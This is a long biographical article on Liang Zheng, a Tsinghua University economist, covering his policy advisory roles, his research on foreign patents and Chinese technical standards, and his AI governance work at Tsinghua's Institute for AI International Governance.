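# Liang Zheng: Tsinghua scholar of innovation policy and AI governance

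## Education, early career and policy advisory posts

Liang Zheng (梁正, family name Liang) is a Chinese economist who works on science and innovation policy and, more recently, on AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI). He is a professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) in Beijing. When the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) interviewed him about AI regulation, the school also listed him as vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), director of a research centre on AI governance, and deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua University (CISTP).

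Liang's publications can be confused with those of two other researchers, as he signs papers both as "Liang Zheng" and, in Western order, as "Zheng Liang". The scientific publisher Begell House's directory, *Authors, Editors and Reviewers*, lists a different Zheng Liang, an engineer in Tsinghua's laboratories for thermal science and power systems, so a Tsinghua address on a paper doesn't establish who wrote it. Another Liang Zheng, whose family name is Zheng, is an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics who publishes on cities, labour markets and Chinese entrepreneurship, subjects close enough to Liang's that someone doing a quick search could confuse the two.

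Most of the career details below come from a few short biographies that his employers and hosts have put online. These agree on the main dates but are not fully independent. The official biography, I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*, matches the one on his own 2022 lecture slides almost word for word, so the two count as one source. Some differences between the pages come only from translation. For example, he is "vice dean" of I-AIIG on one page and "vice president" on another, for the same post.

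### Nankai University

Liang entered the economics department of Nankai University, in Tianjin, in 1993. Nankai recommended him for its master's and doctoral programmes without the usual entrance examinations, a route that Chinese universities reserve for strong students. He received his doctorate in economics in 2003. The fullest account of these years is *Liang Zheng* (2020), a profile on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for Contemporary China Studies.

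He also taught at Nankai's International Business School, first as a lecturer and then as an associate professor, though the dates are unclear. The profile lists this teaching after his doctorate and before his postdoctoral research at Tsinghua, but it dates both the doctorate and the start of the postdoctoral research to 2003. New lecturers rarely become associate professors within a few months, so the list is probably not in strict chronological order.

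He may have joined Nankai's teaching staff while still a doctoral candidate, or kept his post there during his postdoctoral years and left it when he began teaching at Tsinghua in 2006. Chinese universities allow both arrangements, and he could have done both. I-AIIG's biography doesn't mention the Nankai teaching. Because he may still have held the Nankai post then, a paper from about 2003 to 2006 with a Nankai affiliation could well be his.

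### Tsinghua, CISTP and Xue Lan

Liang joined Tsinghua SPPM in 2003. According to the school's *About SPPM*, the university founded it in 2000 as China's first graduate school of public policy. It now has more than 60 faculty members and awards master's degrees and doctorates in public policy and management. It says it has also trained over 80,000 serving officials from central ministries, agencies and local governments, and it runs several research centres jointly with central government agencies. Professors there teach government officials and do research that the government has requested, and Liang's career has followed that pattern closely.

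The Ministry of Science and Technology and Tsinghua jointly founded CISTP in 2003, the year Liang arrived, and it is part of SPPM. Liang (2022), in *Myths and Realities*, told a China–Brazil innovation seminar that CISTP follows scientific trends and foreign policy changes, does academic research, teaches, and advises government and industry. Tsinghua SPPM's *China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua University* (2024) lists a core of just over ten dedicated researchers and more than 40 research fellows.

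The same page lists government work in which CISTP took part, including the national long-term plans for science and for education, research for a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress, and a joint study of China's innovation policies with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The school says that CISTP's recommendations won praise from central and Beijing leaders, but it doesn't identify the recommendations or say what became of them. In an outside ranking from 2018, a think-tank research centre at Zhejiang University of Technology placed CISTP first among China's university think tanks on science and technology, and 21st among university think tanks of all kinds.

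Liang's stated research interests closely match CISTP's programme. Both include the globalisation of research and development, meaning how companies and universities spread their research across borders. Both also include standards and intellectual property, which CISTP covers in its work on national innovation systems, the networks of firms, universities, laboratories and agencies through which countries produce new technology. Liang's papers on patents, foreign companies and technical standards developed in this setting. None of the biographies gives the year he became deputy director.

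Xue Lan, who has written with Liang, is director of CISTP and also heads I-AIIG. He took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and is one of the best-connected scholars of science policy in China. He lectured to study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, in 2003 and 2011. The publisher KeAi's profile, *Lan Xue*, also lists him as a counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet), chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, and dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international graduate college. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, covered his July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily* on the risks of AI.

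Liang is therefore Xue's deputy at two institutes. In September 2022 the two gave companion lectures to a Brazilian audience. Xue (2022), in *Transition from STI Policy to Innovation Policy*, covered the history of Chinese science policy and the rivalry with the United States, while Liang covered the statistics and the company cases. The Politburo lectures and the committee chair are Xue's, although their close association makes it easy to credit Liang with the same access. I-AIIG's biography of Liang lists nothing comparable.

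Liang's promotion beyond associate professor is harder to date. Tsinghua University's profile, dated 20 May 2020, lists him at that rank, as does Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*, an undated page from a US–China dialogue programme in Washington. I don't think these pages show that he was promoted after May 2020, because institutions leave such profiles unchanged for years and the date on a web page may only record when somebody uploaded it. Someone must have edited the Georgetown text in 2018 or later, since it describes him as a former member of a group on which he served until 2018, but the editor could have changed that line and left an old rank in place.

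Liang's own slides listed him as a professor at SPPM by September 2022, and the Tsinghua SPPM faculty list gives him that rank now. A blog post about a seminar in Hong Kong, *CityU Seminar on the challenges and responses of AI to Public Management* (2019), calls him "Prof. Liang Zheng", but English speakers address associate professors that way too. None of these sources gives the year of his promotion.

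### Study and research abroad

In 2010 Liang completed a senior executive programme on leadership at Harvard University's Kennedy School of Government. This was professional training, and all his degrees are from Nankai.

In 2012 Liang spent a year at the Industrial Performance Center of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies how industries innovate and compete. He was a visiting research scholar under Fulbright, the US government's main programme of academic exchange. Three short visits appear only in Georgetown University's biography of him: Stanford's Graduate School of Business in May 2012, the East-West Center in Hawaii in July 2012, and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich in June 2016. The biography gives a single month for each, so they probably lasted weeks. The Stanford and Hawaii visits fell in his Fulbright year and may have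 been side trips from MIT. The Munich visit was the closest to his research on intellectual property, because the institute specialises in the law and economics of patents and competition.

Several of these hosts also have ties to CISTP, whose academic partners include the MIT centre, a Stanford programme on innovative regions and the Kennedy School's Belfer Center. Liang's visits probably came about through CISTP's connections, though no biography says so. By about his early forties, he had first-hand experience of American innovation research, gained when the Chinese and American governments still funded such exchanges.

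### Advisory work for the Chinese government

The first and vaguest entry in Liang's advisory record is that he "participated in" the strategic research for the national Medium- and Long-Term Science and Technology Plan, which set the direction of Chinese science policy for fifteen years. *Becoming a Techno-Industrial Power* (Campbell, 2016) divides that policy since 1949 into four phases, starting with a build-up of heavy industry on the Soviet model. By the early 2000s, China made a great deal of the world's electronics, but the worry was that foreign firms owned much of the technology inside and collected the royalties.

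The State Council issued the plan in 2006 to cover the years to 2020. Under the name "indigenous innovation", it promoted developing technology at home and depending less on foreign patents. Its targets included raising research and development spending to 2.5% of national output by 2020 and cutting reliance on foreign technology to below 30%. It also launched very large state projects, including a passenger aircraft and lunar exploration.

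Before drafting the plan, the government commissioned strategic research that began in 2003 and involved some two thousand experts. CISTP took part as an institution, and Liang, then a new postdoctoral researcher at SPPM, probably worked as a junior member of its team. That would have been a remarkable first assignment for a young economist, but it would not make him an author of the plan. The biographies do not date the work, however, so he could instead have worked on the successor plan for 2021 to 2035.

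According to Tsinghua University, Liang took part in several national consulting projects for the strategic research behind China's 12th (2011–2015) and 13th (2016–2020) Five-Year Plans, the state's general economic programmes. He also led projects for the National Natural Science Foundation and for the government's "soft science" programme, which funds research on policy and management, and took commissions from ministries and companies. Such work is routine for a policy professor in China, and it probably took up more of his time than his committee work.

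From 2014 to 2017 Liang belonged to the expert group of the National Innovation Survey. China set up this statistical system in the early 2010s to measure how much innovation its firms, regions and research bodies produced, since budgets measure only inputs. An expert group for such a survey would normally advise on what to measure and how, but the biographies contain nothing about this group's work or his contribution to it.

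In his 2022 slides, Liang drew repeatedly on the *National Innovation Index Report*, a Chinese ranking of countries, and set flattering figures beside unflattering ones. China stood 12th in the 2021 Global Innovation Index and second in the world in research spending. In 2018, though, it imported $312.1 billion of integrated circuits and exported $84.6 billion, a larger deficit than the one for oil. Its companies ranked 11th for innovation and had not moved in four years. Relative to its size, it put less than half as many people into research as the United States or Japan. Liang concluded that there was "still huge gap" between China and the leaders, and that China still had to learn from the world. He presented these findings sixteen years after a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and his official biography mentions work on such a plan. The slides suggest that he was willing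 to report disappointing results, at least to a foreign audience.

From 2015 to 2018, Liang served on the expert group of the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue, which dealt with disputes over China's policy of indigenous innovation. The two governments began the dialogue in 2010, after American companies complained that China was favouring domestic products in public purchasing and pressing foreign firms for their technology. Science policy officials from both sides met to discuss such measures, with support from outside experts. Liang's research on foreign companies' laboratories in China and his year at MIT made him a natural choice for the Chinese group. The biographies again give no details of what he did there. His term ended in the year that Washington imposed its first tariffs over Chinese technology practices, in response to much the same grievances that the dialogue was meant to settle.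 He has continued such discussions less officially at Georgetown, as a participant in a faculty research group on business and trade.

According to Tsinghua University, Liang has also represented China many times at international meetings, including the OECD's Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy and a research and innovation forum of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic grouping. Governments use the OECD committee to compare their science policies and agree on how to study them. China is not an OECD member but takes part in some of its committees. The university's profile gives no dates or titles of talks, so Liang may have led delegations, presented papers as their academic member, or done something in between. The academic role seems more likely, given his rank in those years and CISTP's joint study with the OECD.

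## Research on patents, foreign companies and technical standards

Before he turned to AI, Liang mainly studied how Chinese companies catch up with foreign ones, and how government policy helps or hinders them. He and Xue Lan examined the patents that foreign companies take out in China. He also worked with Wang Ping, of the China National Institute of Standardization, on who should write the country's technical standards.

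### Foreign patents in China

China's first patent law came into force in April 1985. Until then, new technology belonged to the nation and anyone could use it for free. In *The evolution of China's IPR system and its impact on the patenting behaviours*, Liang and Xue (2010) attribute the shape of the intellectual property system to three forces: the transition to a market economy, the opening of the domestic market, and the government's efforts to build up indigenous innovation. These forces sometimes conflicted. Foreign companies wanted strong protection, while Chinese companies, which had few inventions of their own, had more to gain from rules that let technology spread.

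*A Tale of Two Cities*, a companion study by Liang and Xue from about the same time, describes revisions to the law that show this conflict. The original law did not protect drugs, chemicals or food, which favoured Chinese producers, and it required state-owned firms to get official permission to license out their patents. The 1992 revision extended protection to the excluded industries and lengthened the term of invention patents from 15 to 20 years. The 2000 revision gave state-owned and private firms equal treatment and prepared for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Around the same time, the government began to judge publicly funded projects partly by their patents, and central and local authorities paid subsidies and bonuses to patent applicants.

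For the 2010 paper, Liang and Xue compared foreign and Chinese companies using national and firm-level data. In the companion study, which probably rests on the same or similar data, they used the patent office's statistics for 1985 to 2007 and two samples of companies, one of 652 firms belonging to China's 500 largest corporations and one of 775 firms belonging to the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies by revenue.

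Chinese law offers three kinds of patent. Invention patents require a new technical solution and a full examination. Utility models, which cover a product's shape or structure, and designs, which cover its appearance, don't require a full examination, and economists often call them petty patents. Chinese applicants filed over 99% of the utility models and about 93% of the designs, while foreign applicants mostly sought invention patents.

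| | Chinese | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Invention applications by sample firms, 1985–2004 | 16,109 | 108,747 |
| Sample firms' share of all Chinese or foreign invention applications | 4.62% | 30.47% |
| Grants as a share of invention applications, all applicants, to 2007 | 20.1% | 35.7% |
| Granted inventions still in force, end of 2007 | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| Granted utility models still in force, end of 2007 | 30.1% | 58.0% |

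Companies in the foreign sample filed nearly seven times as many invention applications as those in the Chinese sample (the authors write "about 10 times", which their totals don't support). The authors also treat the last two rows as a sign of quality, because owners must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent and usually stop once it is worth less than the fee. They conclude that foreign companies were far ahead on both measures.

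The figures probably exaggerate the difference in quality. About 96% of the foreign sample's applications followed an earlier application abroad, so those companies had already picked out the inventions that justified the cost of a Chinese patent. Chinese firms applying at home had made no such selection. Their grant rate was also low partly because many of their applications were still waiting for a decision, as Chinese applications were growing very fast up to 2007 and the office takes years to examine an invention.

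The earlier filings abroad suggest that foreign companies were bringing finished research into a market they wanted to protect. Liang and Xue describe the companies' patenting in China as mainly market-oriented and strategic. Many of the companies distrusted the Chinese patent system and at first used it defensively, but they learned to profit from it.

Foreign patents made it harder for Chinese firms to catch up, since a company with patents across a field can deter others from working near it. But they also forced some Chinese firms to find new ways to innovate. A published patent describes the invention, so a competitor can study it and look for another way to achieve the same result.

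The main example of such a firm is Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker. The American company Cisco sued it for patent infringement in early 2003, and the two settled in 2004. Liang and Xue write that the lawsuit directly prompted Huawei's patent strategy. The company set up an advanced research department of more than 1,000 people, bought licences and joined 83 standards organisations. In 2008 it was the world's largest applicant under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets a company seek protection in many countries with one initial application.

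The timing weakens this example. Invention applications by the Chinese sample rose 92% in 2002, before Cisco sued, and the five largest applicants, including Huawei, had led the growth since 1999. The subsidies had also started by then. Huawei filed a third of the Chinese sample's applications, so much of the argument that foreign patents spurred innovation depends on one unusual company. The obstruction is even harder to measure, because a firm that gives up on a field files no patent applications in it.

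Liang is the second author, after Xue, of "Relationships between IPR and Technology Catch-Up: Some Evidence from China", a chapter in *Intellectual property rights, development, and catch up* (2010), edited by Odagiri, Gotō and colleagues. The editors' premise is that poorer countries need technical skills and suitable institutions, including patents, as well as capital and labour. The book covers China alongside countries such as Japan, South Korea, Brazil and India.

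Liang is first author of the follow-up, Liang and Xue (2013), *The evolution of China's IPR system and its impact on the innovative performance*. The title shifts the focus from patenting behaviour to innovative performance. Liang and Xue had already distinguished the two in the companion study, where they wrote, "The main holders of patents may not be the most innovative firms." That study examined American patents granted to inventors with Chinese addresses. Three of the top five corporate holders were parts of Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Microsoft ranked second and Huawei fifth, although Huawei was the largest Chinese applicant in China.

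### From foreign standards to Chinese ones

A patent is worth most when it covers part of a technical standard, an agreed specification that lets products work together or meet a required level of quality or safety. A maker of DVD players, for example, can't avoid a patent on the video format that every disc uses. Chinese factories made huge numbers of these players and paid royalties on them. According to the US National Research Council's *IPR and Standards in Emerging Economies* (2013), such experience convinced the Chinese government that a country with no patents in the standards it used would always be at a disadvantage.

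Wang and Liang (2016) put that decision into a longer history in *Beyond Government Control of China's Standardization System*, a discussion paper for a workshop in Honolulu. They start with the First Emperor, who unified China's script, weights and cart axles in the third century BC, and argue that Chinese governments have seen standards as their responsibility ever since. Under the planned economy, official bodies wrote every standard and firms had to comply. The Standardization Law of the late 1980s made many standards voluntary and allowed firms to write their own, although the government still managed the system.

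Between 1980 and 2000 China mostly borrowed its technical standards. From 1993 the authorities told the committees that drafted Chinese standards to rely mainly on international standards and those of advanced foreign bodies. In *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank, Gong and Zhang count 19,744 Chinese national standards by 2001, of which 8,621 came from international ones. Wang and Liang think this was the right policy for a country with little technology of its own, because a standard contains technical knowledge and adopting one is a cheap way to acquire it.

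From 2000 to 2010 the Chinese government used standards to promote indigenous innovation, through projects that varied considerably in how they treated foreigners. A working group formed in 2002 wrote AVS, a video format intended to help Chinese manufacturers avoid the high royalties on foreign formats. According to the National Research Council, about 30 of the group's roughly 175 members were foreign companies. The group set a licence fee of one yuan per device. WAPI, a security standard for wireless networks, was much more nationalist, and Wang and Liang call it "a very extreme case". They judge the decade's policy a success overall.

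They write that the system's weaknesses began to outweigh its benefits after 2010. Economic growth had slowed from 10.6% in 2010 to 7.3% in 2014, and companies had become able to write standards themselves.

I think the division at 2010 is too sharp. Wang had already published a critique of the system in 2003, and the broadcasting regulator held AVS back for years by adopting a rival foreign format, until it changed course in 2012. Fast growth may have hidden the harm from such conflicts, as Wang and Liang suggest, but it is not evidence that the government's standards were helping.

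### The dispute over patents in national standards

The push for Chinese standards raised the question of what to do when a national standard included somebody's patent. Standards organisations usually ask the owner to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which leaves the price open but prevents the owner from refusing outright. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency in charge of national standards, published a draft policy in 2004. Foreign companies objected, and SAC issued a revised version in November 2009.

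The 2009 draft set off a larger dispute. Foreign companies said it would hold royalties far below normal rates and feared the state would force them to license patents in mandatory standards. Wang and Liang report that SAC received over 2,000 pages of comments from the United States. In January 2010 the China National Institute of Standardization, where Wang works, released rules that dropped some of the disputed terms.

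SAC published another draft in December 2012. As the National Research Council describes it, a patent owner could agree to license for a reasonable fee, agree to license for free, or refuse. If the owner refused, the standard could not include the patent. Anyone who helped to write a standard had to disclose relevant patents, and the state could suspend a standard if it turned out to contain a hidden one. Mandatory standards were not supposed to contain patents. If one did, officials had to negotiate with the patent owner before publishing the standard. Much of this matched Western practice, though the draft was vague about when participants had to disclose patents and how thoroughly they had to search for them. SAC and the patent office issued the final provisions in 2013 and kept the three licensing choices.

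Wang and Liang say that SAC had wanted from the start to balance indigenous innovation against patent protection. They take the episode as proof of how hard it is for a latecomer to favour its own technology through general rules. Given Wang's employer, their account is partly an insider's defence, but the outcome supports their point about latecomers.

Liang's patent data help to explain why both sides cared so much. In digital transmission, a core field of telecommunications, the foreign sample accounted for 4,856 invention applications filed by the end of 2004 and the Chinese sample for 2,675. Lower royalties would therefore have cost foreign companies most. But Huawei had filed 2,107 of the Chinese applications, so it also stood to lose from weak patents.

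Huawei still wanted cheap licences from other companies, and it won one in court. In February 2013 a Shenzhen court ruled that the American patent company InterDigital could charge Huawei no more than 0.019% of a product's price for patents essential to mobile phone standards.

### Competing standards and the LED lighting industry

The most original part of the 2016 paper is about conflict inside the Chinese government. SAC runs the national standards through 537 technical committees. Ministries also issue standards for their own industries, under 64 codes, and provincial governments issue local ones. National standards officially take precedence, but Wang and Liang explain that they often didn't in practice because ministries regarded SAC as a junior agency, and both ministries and local governments had more money and more power over companies than SAC did.

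Ministries and local governments also had different interests. Ministries listened to the large state-owned companies they controlled, while local governments listened to the businesses that paid them taxes. When a national standard didn't suit those companies, the ministry or province could follow its own standard. A firm selling across China might then face several official standards for one product.

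Wang and Liang studied the effects in the LED lighting industry from 2012 to 2014. LEDs save energy, so governments at every level wanted to support them, and about a dozen industry alliances appeared. In each alliance, firms wrote voluntary standards together, but each also had the backing of some government. The alliances refused to recognise one another's work, and some shut members of rival alliances out of meetings. Companies and testing laboratories complained that certain local governments were using alliance standards to protect local producers. Other local governments were considering retaliation.

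One alliance, the CSA, did much better. Its standard CSA 016 specified how the light-emitting module of a street or tunnel lamp connects to the rest of the lamp. A common interface lets a city replace a failed module without returning to the original supplier. Member firms helped with the design and supported the tests, and the alliance finished the standard in 13 months, starting in March 2012. A little over a year after the standard's release, more than 30 companies had begun making street-light modules that followed it.

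Thirteen months from March 2012 ends in spring 2013, but the standard's full name is CSA016-2014, and the article that Wang and Liang cite for the 30 companies appeared in autumn 2014. These dates would fit best if the 13 months covered a first version, released in 2013, and a revised edition followed in 2014.

### The case for government withdrawal

Wang and Liang concluded that the government should leave most voluntary standards to industry and concentrate on mandatory ones, which protect things like health, safety and the environment. They made five proposals:

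1. Ministries and local governments should stop managing voluntary standards altogether, and the law should recognise private standards organisations.
2. A single agency should manage national voluntary standards, alongside a commission with real decision-making power, made up mainly of representatives of industry, consumers, researchers and government.
3. China should develop standards bodies run by industry, strong enough to give the national standards a foundation in the market.
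4. The participants should pay for writing voluntary standards, with a little public money to send experts to international meetings.
5. The government should open testing and certification to the market at the same time.

The State Council had published its own reform plan in March 2015. It encouraged associations and alliances to write standards, and proposed to limit the government's voluntary standards to matters of "public welfare". Wang and Liang welcomed this but judged that the reform had stopped "on the halfway", because ministries and local governments would keep their voluntary standards and almost anything could count as public welfare. The plan also merged their mandatory standards into national ones, and Wang and Liang feared that departments losing this power would try harder to keep the voluntary standards.

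CSA 016 is weak evidence for such a general withdrawal. Street-light makers clearly shared an interest in a common connection and could afford the work. Firms may be much less keen to pay for a standard that mostly benefits consumers or helps a competitor. Wang and Liang don't say how long a comparable government standard took, so it is hard to tell how fast 13 months was. They also say that every alliance in the industry had government backing, so CSA 016 can't show what happens without it.

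The failures in the LED industry are also inconclusive. Wang and Liang blame government rivalry for the quarrels between alliances, and the complaints about local protectionism support their explanation. But private companies fight over standards even without government involvement, as Sony and JVC did over video cassettes.

Evidence from other industries suggests a more limited conclusion. In *Indigenous digital technology standards for development*, Murphree and Breznitz (2018) compared four Chinese digital standards and found that the benefits to firms depended on how the government combined financial and market support with openness to domestic and foreign contributors. This is consistent with Wang and Liang's view of closed meetings, but it implies a larger role for the government than they wanted.

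High-speed rail is an even harder case for them. Gong and Zhang report that 84% of the standards used for the 2017 Fuxing train were Chinese, and that by 2024 China had led the writing of all 13 of the International Union of Railways' system-level standards for high-speed rail. The Chinese state owns the railway and buys the trains, so there was no private market that could have set the standards instead.

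### Alliance standards since the 2017 law

The national legislature revised the Standardization Law in November 2017, and the revision took effect in January 2018. It gave alliance standards the legal status they had lacked, under the name "group standards". Two years earlier, Wang and Liang had found that many provinces would not register the alliances, which left them open to treatment as illegal organisations.

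The law left government more involved in standard-setting than Wang and Liang had wanted. Ministries and provinces kept their voluntary standards, and the legislature let many cities write local standards with provincial approval. It also moved most mandatory standards to the national level, against their advice.

Associations and alliances have since published tens of thousands of group standards. In this respect, Wang and Liang were right to predict that industry would organise itself once the law allowed it. But the number of standards doesn't show how many companies use them, and in 2022 SAC and other departments issued joint guidance on improving the standards' quality.

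Gong and Zhang call the present arrangement "government + market" and consider it a sensible fit for China, but they still see poor coordination between departments as an obstacle to reform. Their example is an emission standard for heavy diesel vehicles, which the environment and industry ministries delayed from 2013 to 2015 because they disagreed about fuel quality. The delay came before most of the reform, so it is better evidence for Wang and Liang's diagnosis than of later progress.

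The government has also kept a role in setting standards for new technologies, rather than leaving them to the alliances. In 2024 the industry ministry announced a 41-member committee to write standards for large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots.

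## Work at the Institute for AI International Governance since 2020

Tsinghua University approved the creation of I-AIIG in April 2020. It is a university-level body, unlike CISTP, which is part of SPPM. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, the institute studies theoretical and policy questions in global AI governance, and one of its aims is to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field.

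The institute's leaders are much better known than Liang. Xue Lan is the dean. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs the academic committee. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary dean, or "honorary chair" in Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). Fu also runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which shares many staff with I-AIIG and holds unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

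Liang is one of two vice deans. The other, Xiao Qian, is also a deputy director of Fu's centre, according to I-AIIG's leadership page. Liang comes from science policy and Xiao from international security, so together they cover the institute's main fields.

I-AIIG has also made recommendations on AI governance within China and analysed what other countries do, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The effect of this work is hard to measure because Chinese officials rarely disclose whose advice they followed.

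The institute has held the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum annually since 2020. The 2023 forum included an event on the safety of advanced AI. The 2025 forum opened at the University of Melbourne on 27 November and ran for two days, with a plenary session and seven panels. According to I-AIIG, nearly 100 experts from six countries, including the United States and Britain, took part alongside representatives of the UN, Microsoft, Google and China Telecom.

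Since 2023, I-AIIG has also organised a forum every July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. I-AIIG reports that it also held two events at the UN in 2026: a side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and a session during the General Assembly in New York in September.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England. Between them, these government bodies tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on safety standards and cooperated with similar bodies abroad. China had no equivalent at first, so foreign officials who wanted to discuss AI safety had to work out whom to approach there.

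Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing comparable work, and recommended five. The Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, did all three kinds of work. They recommended TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, for its standards. They recommended I-AIIG only for international cooperation, because it does policy research and not technical research.

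In 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's official institute. The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders announced in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory. Xue introduced the association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao gave the keynote.

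*AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the industry ministry think tanks CAICT and CCID. The member is therefore Tsinghua as a whole, not I-AIIG, although the association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

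The association's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" describes it better. Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It did not appear set up to test models itself, though several of its members already did so. Singer and colleagues thought the Chinese government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's leaders said they had government backing, but Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

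This arrangement suited I-AIIG, which had good foreign contacts and no laboratory. Liang's part in it is unclear. Singer and colleagues profile four notable figures who helped build the association (Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences), but not Liang. As vice dean of a host institute, he may have helped prepare the launch, but that is a guess.

### Liang as vice dean

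Liang was vice dean of the institute by 29 June 2023, when he visited the Technical University of Munich. No biography gives the date of his appointment, but he may have held the post since the institute's founding about three years earlier.

I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also calls him director of the Center for AI Governance. This is presumably the AI governance research centre listed among his posts in a 2024 CGTN interview. The biographies don't explain what the centre does or how its work differs from I-AIIG's, and I-AIIG's Chinese staff page on Liang lists his other posts but not this one. The centre may be only a small research group, since Chinese professors often head such groups under the name of a centre.

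Most of the evidence for what Liang does as vice dean comes from short news items on I-AIIG's own website. These are good sources for dates and names but poor ones for what the work achieved, because an institute seldom reports that a meeting produced no results.

The Munich trip was Liang's first visit to a foreign partner after the pandemic. He met Christoph Lütge, who directs the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and had sat on I-AIIG's academic committee since 2021. Liang presented I-AIIG's priorities and achievements, and Lütge's researchers discussed Chinese AI governance and the EU's AI Act, which European lawmakers were still negotiating.

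On 23 March 2024, Liang met the president and the executive director of Globethics, an international organisation for ethics in higher education, in Beijing. Gong Ke, a member of I-AIIG's academic committee, had arranged the meeting. Liang described I-AIIG as an institute for research and policy consultation and offered to cooperate on global AI governance. Globethics was most interested in courses on AI governance and the use of AI in universities. I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Meets with Globethics President* (2024) records goodwill on both sides but no agreement.

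On 1 April 2026, Liang led a group to Leju Robotics, a company that makes humanoid robots. The group included Madeline Carr, a visiting professor, and five students from Schwarzman College. They watched robots clear tableware and fold clothes, and the visit also covered the governance of "embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical body), according to I-AIIG (2026).

I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026) reports that Liang gave the keynote on 17 April at an online conference on China's global influence in AI, which I-AIIG organised with a Barcelona institute for international studies. Three days later he welcomed a delegation from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences and explained I-AIIG's work to them.

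Much of this work is academic diplomacy, which Liang had already practiced through the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue and the OECD. The Leju visit is a little different because it kept him in touch with a Chinese company and its products, as his research on patents and standards had.

### The United Nations University hub

Liang's most clearly defined responsibility at I-AIIG is a joint project with the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching organisation. UNU sets up "hubs" with academic institutions and agreed in a memorandum with Tsinghua to create one with I-AIIG. UNU's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, and Yang Bin, vice chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council, later signed the agreement establishing the hub.

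The result is the UNU Hub for Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development. UNU's institute in Macau announced its launch on 7 April 2026 (Pastorin, 2026, *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland*), though the signing may have taken place earlier. A second hub announced with it, at East China Normal University in Shanghai, deals with AI in finance. UNU had already opened a hub on humanitarian technology at Lingnan University in Hong Kong in 2025.

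Liang coordinates the Tsinghua hub with Jaimee Stuart, acting head of research at UNU Macau. The launch announcement, *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), divides the work into three areas:

- Research: joint studies of how to monitor AI risks, evaluate AI systems ethically and govern AI globally, with publications in a book series that UNU produces with Springer.
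- Education: a dual master's degree and internships at UNU, for students who want careers in the UN and other intergovernmental organisations.
- Outreach: international forums, discussions between governments, companies and other groups, and contributions to UNU's Global AI Network.

The hub also has a particular mission to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, by training policymakers and young leaders and offering "practical solutions".

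Nearly all of this was still a plan at the launch. The hub co-organised I-AIIG's Shanghai forum that July. This was a quick start on the third area, but that area was also the easiest for an institute that already held such forums. The dual degree will be a better test of the partnership, since two institutions would have to agree on courses, admissions and fees, and then attract students.

### The Beruniy Prize and the ethics lectures

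In 2023, Uzbekistan's president proposed the UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy Prize, an award for research on the ethics of AI. The first ceremony took place in Samarkand on 6 November 2025. Tsinghua University reports that I-AIIG won as a research institution, and that Xue accepted the medal while Liang and Xiao attended as guests. But the Government of Uzbekistan's *The laureates of the UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy International Prize were announced in Samarkand* (2025) names Xue, Liang and Xiao themselves as laureates.

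Tsinghua's version is probably more exact. In his speech (I-AIIG, 2025), Xue accepted the award on behalf of the institute and introduced Liang and Xiao as colleagues. Liang can fairly claim a share of the institute's prize, but it wasn't awarded for his own research.

The prize brought him some new work in 2026. On 18 June he moderated the first in a series of lectures by the laureates, an online talk by Susan Perry and Claudia Roda of the American University of Paris about digital recordings of testimony from victims and witnesses of mass violence. AI makes it easier to alter such recordings or clone the voices in them. Many of the witnesses have died, and human rights law mainly protects the living. According to I-AIIG's (2026) summary, Perry and Roda argued that the recordings deserve a protection of dignity similar to what the law gives human remains.

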